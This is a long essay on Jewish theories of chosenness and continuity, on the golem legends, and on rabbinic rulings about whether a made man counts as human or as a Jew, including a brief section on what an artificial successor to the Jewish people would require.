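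Conversion is the awkward case for Wyschogrod. He insists that a convert becomes a descendant of the patriarchs through a "theological-biological miracle", with no detectable change in her DNA. Lebens finds this unattractive. The miracle also weakens Wyschogrod's theory, because if God can make anyone into Abraham's seed, nobody's ancestry can rule them out.

### Surviving without being chosen

Mordecai Kaplan (1881–1983), the founder of Reconstructionist Judaism, rejected the idea of a chosen people. He described Judaism as the evolving religious civilization of the Jewish people, and he removed from the prayer book the words thanking God for choosing Israel. In 1945 a group of Orthodox rabbis in New York excommunicated him. In Kaplan's view, the Jewish people continues because its members keep up a common life and want their children to have it.

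Lebens agrees with Kaplan that talk of being a light to the nations sounds arrogant, but thinks that Jews can't do without the doctrine. They don't want to assimilate or to convert everyone else, and he finds it hard to hold both positions without believing that Jews have a role that other people don't have to play. Kaplan could answer that Icelanders manage it, since they would be sorry to see Icelandic disappear but don't want the Portuguese to speak it. But Icelanders can't claim that anyone has a duty to be Icelandic, and Kaplan has trouble explaining why a Jew who is bored with Judaism should stay.

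In *The Election of Israel*, Novak defends the older doctrine that God chose Israel. He traces the modern challenge to this doctrine to Spinoza, the seventeenth-century Amsterdam Jewish philosopher, who held that Israel really did the choosing. Spinoza has long drawn such criticism. *Spinoza and the Election of the Hebrews* (2019) recounts that the German Jewish philosopher Hermann Cohen called him "the great enemy who emerged from our midst" on the eve of the First World War. If Novak is right, a Jew no more chooses to be in the covenant than a child chooses its parents, though a Jew can still choose how to respond to it.

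Emil Fackenheim (1916–2003), a rabbi and philosopher whom the Nazis had held in the Sachsenhausen concentration camp, gave a reason to continue that even an unbeliever might accept. In 1967 he proposed that Auschwitz had added a 614th commandment to the traditional 613, forbidding Jews to hand Hitler a posthumous victory. They must survive as Jews, remember the victims, and despair neither of the world nor of God. He knew that obeying this commandment could endanger later generations. The Nazis murdered people because their grandparents had belonged to the Jewish community, so a couple who raise Jewish children may be exposing their grandchildren to another Hitler. Amram, the father of Moses, had faced the same fear under Pharaoh.

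Wyschogrod was not persuaded by Fackenheim's argument. In an essay on faith and the Holocaust, he imagined a tyrant who sets out to kill every stamp collector. Decent people would have to stop him, but after his defeat nobody would have a duty to keep stamp collecting going. Likewise, an unbeliever who thinks Judaism is worth no more than stamp collecting has no reason to preserve it just because Hitler hated it. The comparison is unfair in one way, since stamp collectors don't raise their children as stamp collectors, and a murdered people leaves relatives. But it suggests that Fackenheim's duty depends on Israel having some value apart from Hitler's hatred of it, and Wyschogrod found that value in God's love for Abraham.

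The Nazis decided the question of membership for many assimilated Jews who thought they had left, forcing them back into their Jewish identity. Rosenberg (1996), in *Particularism and Universalism*, mentions these Jews and a poem about them by Natan Alterman, bitterly titled "You Have Chosen Us".

### A Jew who gives it up

In the book of Joshua, Achan steals from the forbidden spoils of Jericho, and God tells Joshua that "Israel" has sinned. Rabbi Abba bar Zavda comments in Sanhedrin 44a that even though he has sinned, he is Israel. Another rabbi adds the proverb that a myrtle among thorns is still a myrtle, and people call it one. Rabbi Abba's comment is aggadah, and it may originally have concerned the nation as a whole, since God is still calling the nation Israel. In the eleventh century Rashi applied it to individual Jews who had accepted baptism, and ruled that their marriages to Jews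 remained valid.

Wyschogrod holds that a baptized Jew is still a Jew. Halevi's position is similar, since his rabbi says that the disobedient were hated but kept the essence. An article on Yeshiva.co agrees that "even if the deeds change, the choice does not". Maimonides is harder to place. In his commentary on the Mishnah he says that someone who denies a basic principle of the faith has left the community of Israel, and in a letter he describes Abraham as the father of those descendants who keep his ways. Yet in his code an apostate's marriage is valid. He seems to have used one idea of Israel for marriage law and a more demanding one for deciding who has a share in Israel's future.

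For Kaplan, a Jew who drops the rituals is still a full participant if they read the newspapers, raise money for the hospital and argue at the family table. A Jew who gives up those things too has left in every sense Kaplan cared about. Fackenheim addressed both kinds of Jew.

The case is harder over several generations. Wyschogrod's *Israel, the Church, and Election* (1970) pointed out that Jews who joined the Church married other Christians, and their descendants soon forgot where they came from. Under traditional law, every descendant in an unbroken female line is still a Jew. Suppose the only people left with Jewish ancestry were such descendants, perhaps a few hundred thousand Catholics and Lutherans. Jews would still exist, and so would Abraham's offspring, but it is difficult to see how they could be the nation that Jeremiah says will never cease, since none of them would know that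 it existed. Descent alone preserves a legal status, but the nation also needs some members who know about it.

### People who keep the Torah without joining

In about 1930 Donato Manduzio, a disabled war veteran in the southern Italian town of San Nicandro, read the Bible and concluded that its laws were still in force. He gathered a group of neighbours who kept the Sabbath with him. At first he thought the Jews had died out long ago, and he was surprised to learn that some lived in Rome.

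Manduzio's group had no known Jewish ancestors and no court had admitted them, so under Jewish law they were Noahides. In the Talmud, Resh Lakish says that a non-Jew who keeps the Sabbath deserves death, though Rabbi Meir says that a non-Jew who studies the Torah is like a High Priest. Maimonides was kind to Obadiah, who was Abraham's son because he had already converted. But Maimonides rules in his code that a Noahide may not make up a religion or add commandments for himself, and should either convert and accept all the commandments or keep to his own laws.

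Halevi's rabbi likewise refuses to give equal rank to anyone who embraces Judaism "by means of a word alone". Saadia's sentence, as he used it, doesn't help Manduzio either. The San Nicandro group would have been Israel already only on the reversed reading, where the laws are enough to make a nation. Kaplan would presumably have wanted to know whether they had ties to other Jews, and at first they had none.

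Wyschogrod discusses a much larger example, the Christian Church, which claims to be Abraham's children by faith. He says Israel must reject this claim because it is a protest against God's choice. But he also thinks Jews have failed to notice what is good in it, since it shows that some of the nations have come to love the God of Abraham. In his view, they can have their own covenant with God, and Israel ought to welcome it. So he would deny that a people who kept the Torah without being born Jewish or converting had become Israel, but he would not deny that God cared for them.

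The San Nicandro group converted formally in 1946, and most of them moved to Israel soon afterwards.

### What a successor would need

None of these writers was thinking about artificial beings, so we can only infer what they would require of an artificial successor to Israel. Halevi would require birth. On Strickman's reading, a successor people made up entirely of converts could keep the whole Torah immediately, but it would need to have children because the converts themselves could not be prophets.

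Maimonides sets no requirement about ancestry, which makes him the most open of these thinkers. The being must be able to give up idols, know that God is one and take on all the commandments, and a court must then accept it. Whether a machine could ever stand before that court is a separate question. Saadia would require the successor to keep the laws, but his argument doesn't establish what else he would require.

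On Wyschogrod's view, an artificial successor could continue the covenant only if it had a body that belonged to Abraham's family, by birth or by the miracle of conversion. A community of bodiless scholars would be close to the opposite of what he thought God wanted, however well they knew the Talmud. For Novak, election is God's choice, so no human engineer could confer it. People can at most recognise it where the law says they should, in a Jewish mother's child or in a convert.

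Kaplan asks only for a share in the common life, so his conditions are the least formal and might be the easiest to meet. But the Jews would have to want to share that life, and a successor that arrived after they had gone would have nobody to share it with. Fackenheim would look at what had happened to the Jews, because if they had died out and something else recited their prayers, Hitler would have the world without Jews that he wanted.

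All of these writers value the Torah, and some value it above everything, but preserving Judaism's texts is different from continuing the Jewish people. Resh Lakish recalls (Sukkah 20a) that Israel forgot the Torah more than once, and each time someone came up from Babylonia and restored it. This was possible because there was still a people to restore it to. A library or a well-trained machine might preserve every word of the Talmud for a thousand years and be very useful to any Jews who were left.

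Conversion could not restart the Jewish people by itself, because it requires judges who are already Jews. The rabbis treat Sinai as a mass conversion without such judges, so God could presumably do this again, but nobody else has the authority. Manduzio thought he was taking up the religion of an extinct people, but if he had been right, no one could have admitted him.

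## What do the golem stories say about people made by people?

In Genesis 12:5, Abraham leaves for Canaan with his wife, his nephew, their belongings and "the souls that they had made in Haran". One rabbi in *Genesis Rabbah*, a collection of biblical interpretation from about the fifth century, says that everybody in the world together could not bring a single mosquito to life. He therefore takes the souls to be converts, who already had parents, and infers from the word "made" that converting a gentile is like creating him. Michal got similar credit for raising her sister's sons.

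Rava thought that people could do much more.

### Rava's man and the calf

Sanhedrin 65b is largely about mediums and sorcerers. Shortly before Rava speaks, Rabbi Akiva remarks that a man who fasts and sleeps in a graveyard can bring an unclean spirit upon himself. Someone who fasts for a pure spirit ought to succeed too, he says, but "your iniquities have separated" people from God (Isaiah 59:2). Rava reasons from the same verse that if only sin separates people from God, a person without sin could create a world as God did.

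The story of the man Rava made takes up twenty-three words of Aramaic, by the count in The New Atlantis' *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice*. Nobody in it explains why Rava made the man, why he sent him to Rabbi Zeira, or why Zeira orders the man to return to his dust. The order recalls God's words to Adam after the sin in Eden, that he is dust and will return to dust.

Translators disagree about what Zeira says just before it. The Posen Library version has a statement about "colleagues", but Gershom Scholem, the twentieth-century historian who founded the academic study of Jewish mysticism, translates it as a question in his *Encyclopaedia Judaica* entry: "Are you one of the companions?" Moshe Idel, in *Golems and God* (2003), takes the same Aramaic word to mean "magicians". Zeira has recognized a friend's experiment if the word means colleagues, but is disposing of a piece of sorcery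 if it means magicians.

Two other rabbis, Hanina and Oshaya, studied the "Book of Creation" every Friday, and each time a calf appeared, which they ate on the Sabbath. In *The Golem in Berlin* (2016), Schäfer reads the whole passage as irony. On his reading, only a sinless person could create a world, no such person exists, and the rabbis who try get a man who can't talk and a small calf for dinner. The mute man does seem to fall short of Rava's boast. But Schäfer counts the calf as a failed attempt at a human, whereas the Talmud doesn't suggest that the two rabbis were trying to make one, and they got a calf every week. The editors also seem to offer the calf in support of Rava's claim, which they probably wouldn't do if they were mocking it.

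### How a book of letters became a manual

The Talmud connects the book with the making of the calf, not the man. The book's title is uncertain, since some copies have "laws of creation" instead, and scholars disagree about whether either title refers to the *Sefer Yetzirah* that survives. They disagree just as sharply about when and where it was written.

In the surviving book, God creates with the twenty-two letters of the Hebrew alphabet. He carves them, weighs them and combines each with all the others, which gives 22 × 21 ÷ 2 = 231 pairs, the "gates" through which every creature comes into being. The order of the letters matters, because the Hebrew words for "delight" and "plague" use the same ones. At the end, Abraham studies the letters and repeats what God did. Some copies add the verse about the souls made in Haran, which in this context no longer seems to be about converts.

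None of this explains how to make a man, but Rashi commented that Rava had used *Sefer Yetzirah*. The seventeenth-century rabbi Isaiah Horowitz repeats the comment in a passage in Sefaria's *The Bride of Golem*.

In a late midrash, which Idel dates to between the eighth and eleventh centuries, even God has to consult the book while he works, like a builder with a drawing. Abraham then tries to study it alone and understands nothing, until a heavenly voice asks whether he is setting himself up as God's equal and tells him to find a partner. He studies for three years with Noah's son Shem, and they learn how to create a world. Rava also wants to work alone, but Zeira persuades him to study in company. After three years they make a calf to celebrate, slaughter it, forget everything they have learned and have to study for another three years. Zeira, who destroys the creature in the Talmud, is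 one of the makers in this version.

The mystics of the Rhineland later wrote instructions for making a golem. Sefaria summarizes those of Eleazar of Worms, who died in 1238. Two partners who have studied the book for three years gather fresh mountain soil, knead it in running water and shape a figure. They then circle it quickly, reciting the 231 letter pairs with different vowels and the names of God. Each pair corresponds to a part of the body. Reciting in one direction makes a male, and in the other a female. According to Scholem, writers in this circle were the first to use "golem" regularly for such a creature. The word occurs once in the Bible, in Psalm 139:16, where it means something still unformed. In the Talmud, Adam is a golem in the second hour of the day God makes him.

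### The man who asked Jeremiah to unmake him

The late midrash continues with Ben Sira, the child in the bathhouse legend, here the son of the prophet Jeremiah. He too wants to study the book alone, but a voice tells him that two are better than one, so he goes to his father. After three years, they create a man who can speak.

The man Jeremiah and Ben Sira create has three Hebrew words from Jeremiah 10:10 on his forehead, usually translated "the Lord God is truth". He uses a knife to scrape off the first letter of *emet*, "truth", which leaves *met*, "dead". Jeremiah asks why, and the man answers with a parable. People once made a skilled builder their king, but when others learned his trade, they deserted him for the newcomers. The man explains that God created the world from this book, and his creatures made him their king. Now that Jeremiah and Ben Sira have also used it to create, people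 will desert God for them. The two ask what they should do. The man tells them to turn the letters backward, and when they do, he becomes dust and ashes.

A thirteenth-century Kabbalist's version of the parable is about business. An architect teaches two men his craft, and they quarrel with him, set up on their own and charge six groats for work he charged a thaler for. Jeremiah tears his clothes when he sees what the artificial man is doing. He concludes that people should study these matters to know the Creator's power, but not put them into practice. In a version from the circle of the Rhineland pietist Judah he-Hasid, Adam also had *emet* on his forehead, and God erased the letter when he wanted him to die. The artificial man begs his makers not to create another, in case people go astray as they did in the time of Adam's grandson Enosh, when, by rabbinic tradition, idolatry began.

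The man Jeremiah and Ben Sira make fears that other people will put his makers in God's place. He doesn't complain that he is suffering or dangerous, and he doesn't accuse his makers of pride. Idel points out that they had no wish to compete with God. Nobody in the tale worries that made men might replace men who are born.

Scholem read the altered inscription as "God is dead" and compared it with Nietzsche. The political philosopher Eric Voegelin adopted this reading and concluded that making a man by magic presupposes the murder of God. Idel rejects Scholem's reading. He thinks all three words on the forehead are names of God, so erasing the letter leaves God's names followed by the word "dead", which describes the artificial man. In the parable, the first builder also loses his customers but does not die. Idel's reading fits the story better, since the man says nothing about God dying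 and then dies himself. Scholem's fits ordinary grammar better, because a medieval reader who saw the three words without the story could easily have taken them as a sentence.

Idel also notices that the voice from heaven allows people to study and use the book, while the man tells them to stop. He suspects that someone joined two traditions and that the objection came from the *Nabatean Agriculture*, an Arabic work on magic and farming that circulated by the tenth century. In that book a sorcerer makes a man with perfect limbs who opens and closes his eyes. The man cannot speak or think, but he lives for a year without food. The king forbids the sorcerer to make another, to protect the faith of the masses. The resemblance is close, though Idel can't say whether the midrash borrowed from the Arabic book or both used an older source. The objection may not need a foreign source, since the rabbis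 already told of angels who mistook Adam for God and wanted to worship him.

### The servant who grew

According to Scholem, German Jews began in the fifteenth century to tell stories of golems who did their makers' chores. In the early seventeenth century, the Cretan scholar Joseph Solomon Delmedigo wrote that such legends were "told by all". The first rabbi said to have had a golem that grew dangerously was Elijah of Chelm, who died in 1583.

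Jacob Emden, a descendant of Elijah of Chelm, tells the story in a responsum as he heard it from his father, Tzvi Ashkenazi. When Elijah saw that the golem kept growing, he feared it would destroy the world. He pulled the holy name from its forehead and it crumbled to dust, but it scratched his face as he did so. Father and son both took golems seriously enough to treat them as a legal question. Emden was born more than a century after Elijah's death, so the story is a family tradition, not an eyewitness account.

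In later versions, the golem's daily growth becomes a problem. Triple Ampersand (2022) quotes an account of a mute servant who understands orders fairly well and must never leave the house. He puts on weight every day until he is stronger than everyone else in the house, and the family, afraid of him, rub out the first letter on his forehead. In a version Jakob Grimm published in 1808, a careless owner lets his golem grow so tall that he can't reach its forehead. He orders it to take off his boots and erases the letter when it bends down, but the clay falls on him and crushes him.

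Idel writes that in the medieval tales, the danger is that people might worship whoever made the artificial man, because a man like Jeremiah's is so well made. By the time of the golem of Chelm, the danger is that the maker can't control what he made.

Judah Loew of Prague, known as the Maharal, died in 1609. Scholem finds no basis for the golem legend in Loew's life or in the years close to it, and thinks storytellers transferred it to him from Elijah of Chelm, apparently in the second half of the eighteenth century. *Brave New Golems*, in the Jewish Review of Books, dates the Prague story to the seventeenth century at the earliest. Schäfer says nobody knows how Loew became famous as a golem-maker.

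In a version Leopold Weisel printed in 1847, Loew's clay servant chops wood, carries water and sweeps the streets all week, and Loew takes the holy name from its mouth before each Sabbath so that it can rest. One Friday he forgets. The golem tears down houses and uproots trees, but the congregation in the Old New Synagogue has not yet begun the Sabbath, so Loew still has time to pull out the name.

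The golem who defends Jews is younger still. In 1909 Yudl Rosenberg, a Polish rabbi, published *The Wondrous Deeds of the Maharal of Prague with the Golem* and claimed that it came from a manuscript three centuries old. He had written it himself after the blood libels of the 1890s, in which Christians accused Jews of killing children for their blood. His golem can't speak but finds other ways to communicate. It works as the synagogue's beadle and looks human enough to go on missions outside the ghetto. Chayim Bloch then plagiarized the book in German. The story of the golem as defender is therefore evidence of Jewish fears around 1900, not of what Loew, the Maharal, believed.

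### Scholem's ritual and Idel's perfection

Scholem's essay "The Idea of the Golem", which began as a 1955 lecture, treats the medieval golem as part of an inner experience. Mystics who had finished studying *Sefer Yetzirah* danced around the clay, recited the letters, felt it come alive and immediately reversed the process. Scholem calls the purpose "purely psychic". He also thinks that anyone who makes a golem is "in some sense competing with God's creation of Adam", whether the maker means to emulate God or oppose him.

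Idel accepts that the golem often belonged to mystical practice, but he thinks Scholem made too much of the competition with God. In *Golem* (1990), according to the publisher's summary, he argues that the idea of the golem gave the Jewish elite an exceptional status, since their knowledge of Hebrew gave them supernatural powers. He develops the point in *Golems and God* by discussing Kabbalists who saw making a man as a sign that the maker had reached perfection. Isaac of Acre, writing around 1300, says that Jeremiah and Ben Sira had risen to the rank of archangels. A man that close to God is using a power that God shares with him, so it makes little sense to call him God's rival.

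Idel's example of real rivalry with God is Simon Magus, a magician whom early Christian writers made the villain of several stories. Simon boasts that he made a boy by turning air into water, water into blood and blood into flesh, and that this was nobler than God's work because God had started with earth. Scholem had linked these transformations with the later golem recipes. Idel objects that Simon relies on his own power, whereas the Jewish makers rely on letters and a book.

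Idel has read many more of the texts than Scholem used, and he argues persuasively that they rarely express a fear of competing with God. But one text, by the thirteenth-century mystic Abraham Abulafia or someone close to him, explains in detail how to make a likeness of a man and then forbids anyone to do it, because it is the Creator's work. Idel takes the long instructions more seriously than the short prohibition, but a writer may describe a technique in detail because he respects its power.

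Some evidence suggests that the golem was more than an inner experience for some people who tried to make one. Elijah, the great eighteenth-century Talmudist of Vilna, told a disciple that as a boy he had begun to make one and stopped when he saw a vision. Yet neither Scholem nor Idel describes medieval mystics who wanted the creature to stay alive. Bilski, in *Jewish Mysticism*, writes that the mystics returned it to lifeless matter as soon as it came alive.

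### Speech

Most writers who discuss why Rava's man was silent conclude that no human being can give a creature speech. In the early fifteenth century Shimshon ben Shmuel wrote that a maker could give a body vitality, but that it was still "called dead" because it could not speak or know God. According to a prayer book of 1560, people can make a new creature with *Sefer Yetzirah*, but only God can make it talk. The sixteenth-century Kabbalist Moses Cordovero went further and denied that the maker could supply any level of soul.

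In his commentary on Sanhedrin, Loew argued that Rava, by purifying himself and studying the divine names, came close enough to God to create, but could not create his own equal, just as God cannot create another God. This argument seems to imply that parents can't produce their equals either, though they do. Loew could answer with another Talmudic passage (Niddah 31a), in which a child has three partners. The father and mother supply the body, while God supplies the soul, and with it sight, hearing, understanding and speech. So parents don't make their equal alone, whereas Rava had only dust and his own merit.

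A few Kabbalists left open the possibility that a made person could speak. Nathan ben Sa'adyah Harar, a pupil of Abulafia, wrote that Rava did not "yet" merit to give his man a speaking soul, and Idel infers from the word "yet" that a more perfect man might. Isaac of Acre, who was probably Nathan's pupil, says explicitly that some people have done it. He writes that most people who succeed in making a man can draw down only an animal soul, which perishes with the body, but that Jeremiah, Ben Sira and a very few like them drew down a soul that could speak and reason. For both writers, Rava's man is silent because of Rava's rank, not because a made person can never speak.

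### Children and heirs

Sefaria's sheet on golem women translates a comment by an anonymous Kabbalist, perhaps of the thirteenth century, on the rabbinic saying that a man without sons is like a dead man. The Kabbalist says such a man is like a golem, a shape without true form. Someone with wonderful powers might make a man who speaks, he says, but could not give him intellect or the power to have children, which only God can give. The comment is harsh toward childless people, but it is the most direct statement about succession in these texts, and it rules out succession for the golem.

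The stories include golem women, but they have no children either. Delmedigo reports that the eleventh-century poet Solomon ibn Gabirol made a woman who waited on him. When someone denounced him to the authorities, he took her apart to show that she was only pieces of wood and hinges. In Rashi's commentary, Joseph tells his father Jacob that his brothers are sexually immoral. Horowitz defends the brothers by suggesting that they had been going about with women they had made using the holy names. His defence depends on these women having no parents, though Joseph wrongly assumed they did.

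No maker in these premodern stories calls his golem a son. In the tale of Jeremiah, the father and son are the makers. Idel thinks golem-making can still be understood as "a sort of reproduction", in which the master stamps matter with something from his own soul. He also likens the two scholars, who must work together, to a husband and wife. He offers both ideas as interpretations. The description of a golem as a son comes from a poem by the twentieth-century Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges, in which the rabbi of Prague looks at his creature and wonders how he could have "engendered this grievous son".

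No maker intends a golem to inherit from him, either. Most golems in the later legends are servants, and Weisel lists as advantages that they don't eat, drink, need wages or answer back when scolded. Rosenberg's golem comes closest to helping the people of Israel continue, but it does so by protecting Jewish families so that their own children can carry on.

In one medieval text, a golem may be able to outlast its maker. In *Sefer Tagi*, from the circle of Judah he-Hasid or Eleazar of Worms, the righteous create a man who will return to the dust "if he will sin". Idel concludes that without sin the man might in principle live forever. However, "he" is ambiguous and could refer to the maker. In either case, the created man is inferior to Adam, whom God made with greater wisdom.

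*Sefer ha-Ne'elam*, an anonymous work from the end of the thirteenth century, uses the man Rava made in an argument against murder. The author reasons that since Rava could make a man and the righteous could make worlds, human beings must have a great heavenly power. Killing a person therefore diminishes that power, and even the divine world above it. The author admires the people who can make a golem, but doesn't ask what anyone loses when the golem returns to dust.

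Weisel wrote that pieces of Loew's clay golem were still in the attic of the Old New Synagogue more than two centuries after the rabbi's death.

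## Did rabbinic jurists count a golem as human or as a Jew?

Hardly anyone in the golem stories asks whether a maker who destroys his golem has killed a person. Tzvi Ashkenazi raised that question in 1712 while answering another one about prayer. Much of what later rabbis wrote about a golem's legal status responds to him.

Ashkenazi (1656–1718) served as a rabbi in Sarajevo, Altona and Amsterdam, and seldom kept a post for long. Manning (2016) recounts in *R' Tzvi Ashkenazi* that he lost his Altona post after a dispute about a chicken that appeared to have no heart. Another rabbi declared the chicken unfit to eat, but Ashkenazi ruled it kosher because no creature can live without a heart, so a cat had presumably eaten the missing one. He was used to unusual cases, and as a descendant of Elijah of Chelm he had a family interest in golems.

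### The tenth man

Some of the holiest prayers, such as the Kaddish and the Kedushah, require a minyan of ten Jews. In a one-paragraph responsum, *Chakham Tzvi 93*, Ashkenazi asks whether a man made with *Sefer Yetzirah*, like Rava's or Elijah's, could be one of the ten.

He first gives a reason not to count a golem in the quorum. In Leviticus 22:32, God says that he will be sanctified "within the children of Israel", and the rabbis apply this verse to the quorum. A man made from dust does not seem to be one of Israel's children.

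Ashkenazi's argument that a golem may belong to Israel starts from the saying that whoever raises an orphan counts as having given birth to him. If Michal could be a mother to her sister's sons, then a golem may belong to Israel too, because the works of the righteous "are themselves their progeny". Grossman (2024), in *Jewish Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence and Synthetic Biology*, suggests that Ashkenazi took this phrase from Rashi's comment on Genesis 6:9. The verse announces the offspring of Noah and then praises Noah's character, and Rashi explains that the chief offspring of the righteous are their good deeds. Ashkenazi also counts a man of clay among a righteous person's works, a step Bleich calls astonishing.

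Ashkenazi also does not mention a gap in this step. The saying about orphans concerns who deserves credit as a parent, and Michal's boys were Israelites before she took them in. If a Jewish couple adopts a non-Jewish baby, the baby still has to convert to become Jewish. So even if Rava deserved a father's credit for his golem, that alone would not make the golem a Jew.

Ashkenazi concludes that the man Rava created could not have counted as the tenth for prayer, because Rabbi Zeira told him to return to his dust. Ashkenazi takes this to mean that Zeira killed him, and argues that Zeira would not have removed him from the world if he could have been of use in this way.

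This argument would make little sense if Zeira had committed murder, so Ashkenazi has to explain why he had not. He cites Genesis 9:6, usually translated as "Whoever sheds the blood of man, by man shall his blood be shed". The Hebrew for "by man" can also mean "in man". On that reading, the verse concerns the blood of a man within a man, meaning someone who formed in his mother's womb. Rava's man had no mother, so killing him was not murder. Ashkenazi says Zeira still should not have destroyed him if he was useful, so on this reasoning usefulness is a golem's only protection.

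The English translation on Sefaria calls the golem "it". Hebrew has no neuter pronoun, so Ashkenazi had to write "him", and the pronoun doesn't show what he thought the golem was.

### What Zeira's act can prove

In his responsum, Ashkenazi uses a verse to show that destroying a golem isn't murder, and he infers from Zeira's destruction of the golem that it can't count toward the quorum. As Grossman notes, he doesn't explain whether the golem falls short because it isn't a Jew or because it isn't human. Bleich thinks Ashkenazi at first assumes it is human, since otherwise he would hardly have needed the verse. Jewish Journal's *Of Monsters and Minyans* (2025) attributes a different, simpler argument to Ashkenazi, in which he notices that nobody considered Zeira a murderer and concludes that the golem was never fully human.

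A writer in The Jewish Link (2025) agrees that a golem cannot count but finds Ashkenazi's reasoning "hardly rigorous". The weakest part is the premise that Zeira would have spared a useful man, because Zeira may have had another reason to destroy him. Chaim Joseph David Azulai, a leading jurist of the later eighteenth century, suggested that Zeira was afraid of what the man might do. According to Jacob Emden, Ashkenazi's son, Elijah of Chelm destroyed his golem for the same reason. If Zeira thought the man was dangerous, he could have destroyed him even if the man would have counted as the tenth at prayers.

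Emden objected to his father's proof on different grounds. Rava's man could not speak, and Emden argued that he could not hear either. Under the traditional rule, a deaf-mute does not count towards the ten. Rava's man would therefore have been ineligible even with human parents, so his destruction is no evidence about a golem who could talk. Azulai made the same point. Neither wanted to count a golem, but as Bleich observes, their objection leaves Ashkenazi's original argument for counting one unrebutted.

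Ashkenazi later gave his conclusion better support in an addendum, which Manning reproduces in Hebrew. He reports finding that the Kabbalist Moses Cordovero had denied such a creature any human soul, and writes that a being without one has nothing to do with prayers that require ten souls of Israel. He adds that only people bound by the commandments can make up the ten. Some authorities would count even a baby in its cradle, but they do so because the baby, unlike a golem, will grow up to have duties.

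The point about duties gives a reason for excluding golems that is not in the original responsum. But it assumes that a golem can never be bound by the commandments, which anyone who considered a golem a Jew would dispute. Another of Ashkenazi's sons, Meshulam, reported that his father eventually ruled clearly against counting a golem. The *Mishnah Berurah*, a commentary on daily law that many Orthodox Jews follow, refers readers to the responsum without discussing it.

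### A man within a man

On Ashkenazi's reading of Genesis 9:6, killing someone is murder only if the victim was once a fetus. The phrase "a man within a man" comes from Sanhedrin 57b, where the rabbis ask who this could be and answer that it is a fetus in its mother's womb. They conclude that a Noahide who kills a fetus has committed a capital crime. The rabbis used the verse to protect fetuses, whom the ordinary translation might leave out, while Ashkenazi uses it to exclude anyone who was never a fetus.

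Gershon Hanokh Leiner, the nineteenth-century Hasidic leader of Radzyn in Poland, objected that Adam had no mother. On Ashkenazi's reading, anyone could have killed Adam without guilt, which Leiner thought absurd, since God had made Adam as the model human being. The objection is strong because, in the biblical account, every human being descends from someone no woman bore. According to Grossman, both Leiner and Asher Weiss, a contemporary authority, also point out that the Talmud, the midrash and the medieval jurists' writings contain no trace of such an exemption.

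Bleich adds two objections. First, the rabbis probably meant that murder includes killing even a man within a man, which does not imply that it excludes killing anyone else. Second, the verse belongs to the laws for Noah's descendants, while other verses prohibit murder for Jews. Any exemption in it would therefore apply only to a non-Jewish killer, and Zeira was a Jew. If Bleich is right, the verse does not clear Zeira, and anyone who wants to clear him has to argue that the man he destroyed was not human.

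Birth is more secure as a sufficient condition for human status than as a necessary one. In a passage that Manning quotes, the physician Avraham Steinberg and the biologist John Loike accept Ashkenazi's reading and apply it to clones, whom Bleich and Broyde consider human on other grounds. Steinberg and Loike conclude that killing a clone would be murder because a clone grows in a woman's womb. Someone who rejects the exemption for golems can still accept their conclusion about clones.

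The jurists also let origin decide the status of animals. Isaiah Horowitz, who defended Joseph's brothers by supposing that their women were golems, gave a similar explanation for why Joseph thought he saw them eating limbs from live animals. The animals were created with holy names and had no parents, so they did not need ritual slaughter. Malbim, a nineteenth-century commentator, was troubled that Abraham served his three visitors milk with meat, which Jewish law forbids. He proposed that Abraham had made the calf with *Sefer Yetzirah*, so the prohibition did not apply. Tzadok ha-Kohen of Lublin, a Hasidic thinker, ruled out sacrificing such a calf because Leviticus 22:27 sets the terms for sacrificing an ox, sheep or goat that "is born".

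The claim that a made calf is not legally cattle is weak support for concluding that a made man is not legally a man, and for deciding whether he may be killed. Laws about food and sacrifice can depend on fine points of wording, and Horowitz and Malbim were both trying to show that admired ancestors had not sinned.

### A beast in human shape

In his own responsum (*She'elat Ya'avetz* 2:82), Emden asks what Rava's golem understood. Rava sent him to Zeira, which suggests he could hear an instruction. The law treats a mute person who can hear as fully competent, so the golem would be competent too. Emden answers that if the golem had been able to hear, he could also have spoken. The golem must have followed gestures instead, as a trained dog does when it fetches something from a neighbour. Emden concludes that the golem had no intelligence at all.

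According to Bais HaVaad's summary, Emden applies this to the ten people needed for communal prayer. Deaf-mutes, insane people and minors are human but don't count towards the ten, so a golem, which understands less than they do, can't count either. At the end of the responsum, Emden quotes Abraham Azulai, a seventeenth-century Kabbalist and an ancestor of the jurist Azulai. Abraham Azulai held that a golem is a beast in human shape with only an animal's vitality, and that killing it is no sin.

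These are two separate arguments. The argument that a golem does not understand would not apply to one that did, but the argument that its life is of the animal kind still would. Emden does not say which argument he would have kept if he had met a golem that could answer him.

His inference from silence is also doubtful. In at least one of the legends, the servant is mute but understands orders fairly well. The old rule about deaf-mutes depended on a belief that people who could neither hear nor speak could not develop normal intelligence. Grossman notes that rabbis have debated the rule at length since the nineteenth century, because deaf people do have normal intelligence. If silence misled the jurists about human beings, it was weak evidence of what Rava's man understood.

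### Speech and the soul

Kabbalists distinguish several levels of the soul, including, in ascending order, *nefesh*, *ruach* and *neshamah*. Cordovero called it "preposterous" that a golem's maker could supply any of these, and concluded that Rava's man had "mere life", which put him roughly on the level of an animal.

Samuel Eidels (the Maharsha), a Polish commentator born a generation later, ties speech in his comment on the story to the *neshamah*, the highest of the three. Rava could not create a *neshamah*, so the man could not speak and had only the spirit of life that animals also have. Eidels takes his language from Ecclesiastes 3:21, where the human spirit goes upward and the spirit of the beast goes down to the earth, and uses it to explain why Zeira sent the man back to his dust.

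Cordovero denies that anyone could ever give a golem a soul, while Eidels says only that Rava could not. Bleich infers that if Rava had succeeded, Zeira would not have objected to the man's existence. This inference seems fair, but Eidels does not state it.

Bleich also notes that Zeira must have known the man before him was a golem before he spoke to him. Otherwise he could not have told a golem from a mute man. So even for those who treat speech as the sign of a soul, silence cannot have been the whole test, though it would have confirmed what Zeira already suspected.

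Judah Asad, a nineteenth-century rabbi, used the soul to explain why Ashkenazi thought the question worth asking. The *Shulchan Aruch* allows a congregation to count a man who has fallen asleep. The Taz, one of its main commentators, objects that the soul leaves the body during sleep, so a sleeping man is half dead. Asad reasons that if a sleeping man cannot count because his soul is away, a golem, which has no soul, certainly cannot. Ashkenazi must therefore have sided with the *Shulchan Aruch*, or he would have had no question to ask. But Asad defends the *Shulchan Aruch* by arguing that God's presence rests on any group of ten and keeps the sleeper's soul in his body. This defence gives no reason to count a golem, since it relies on the sleeper still having his soul.

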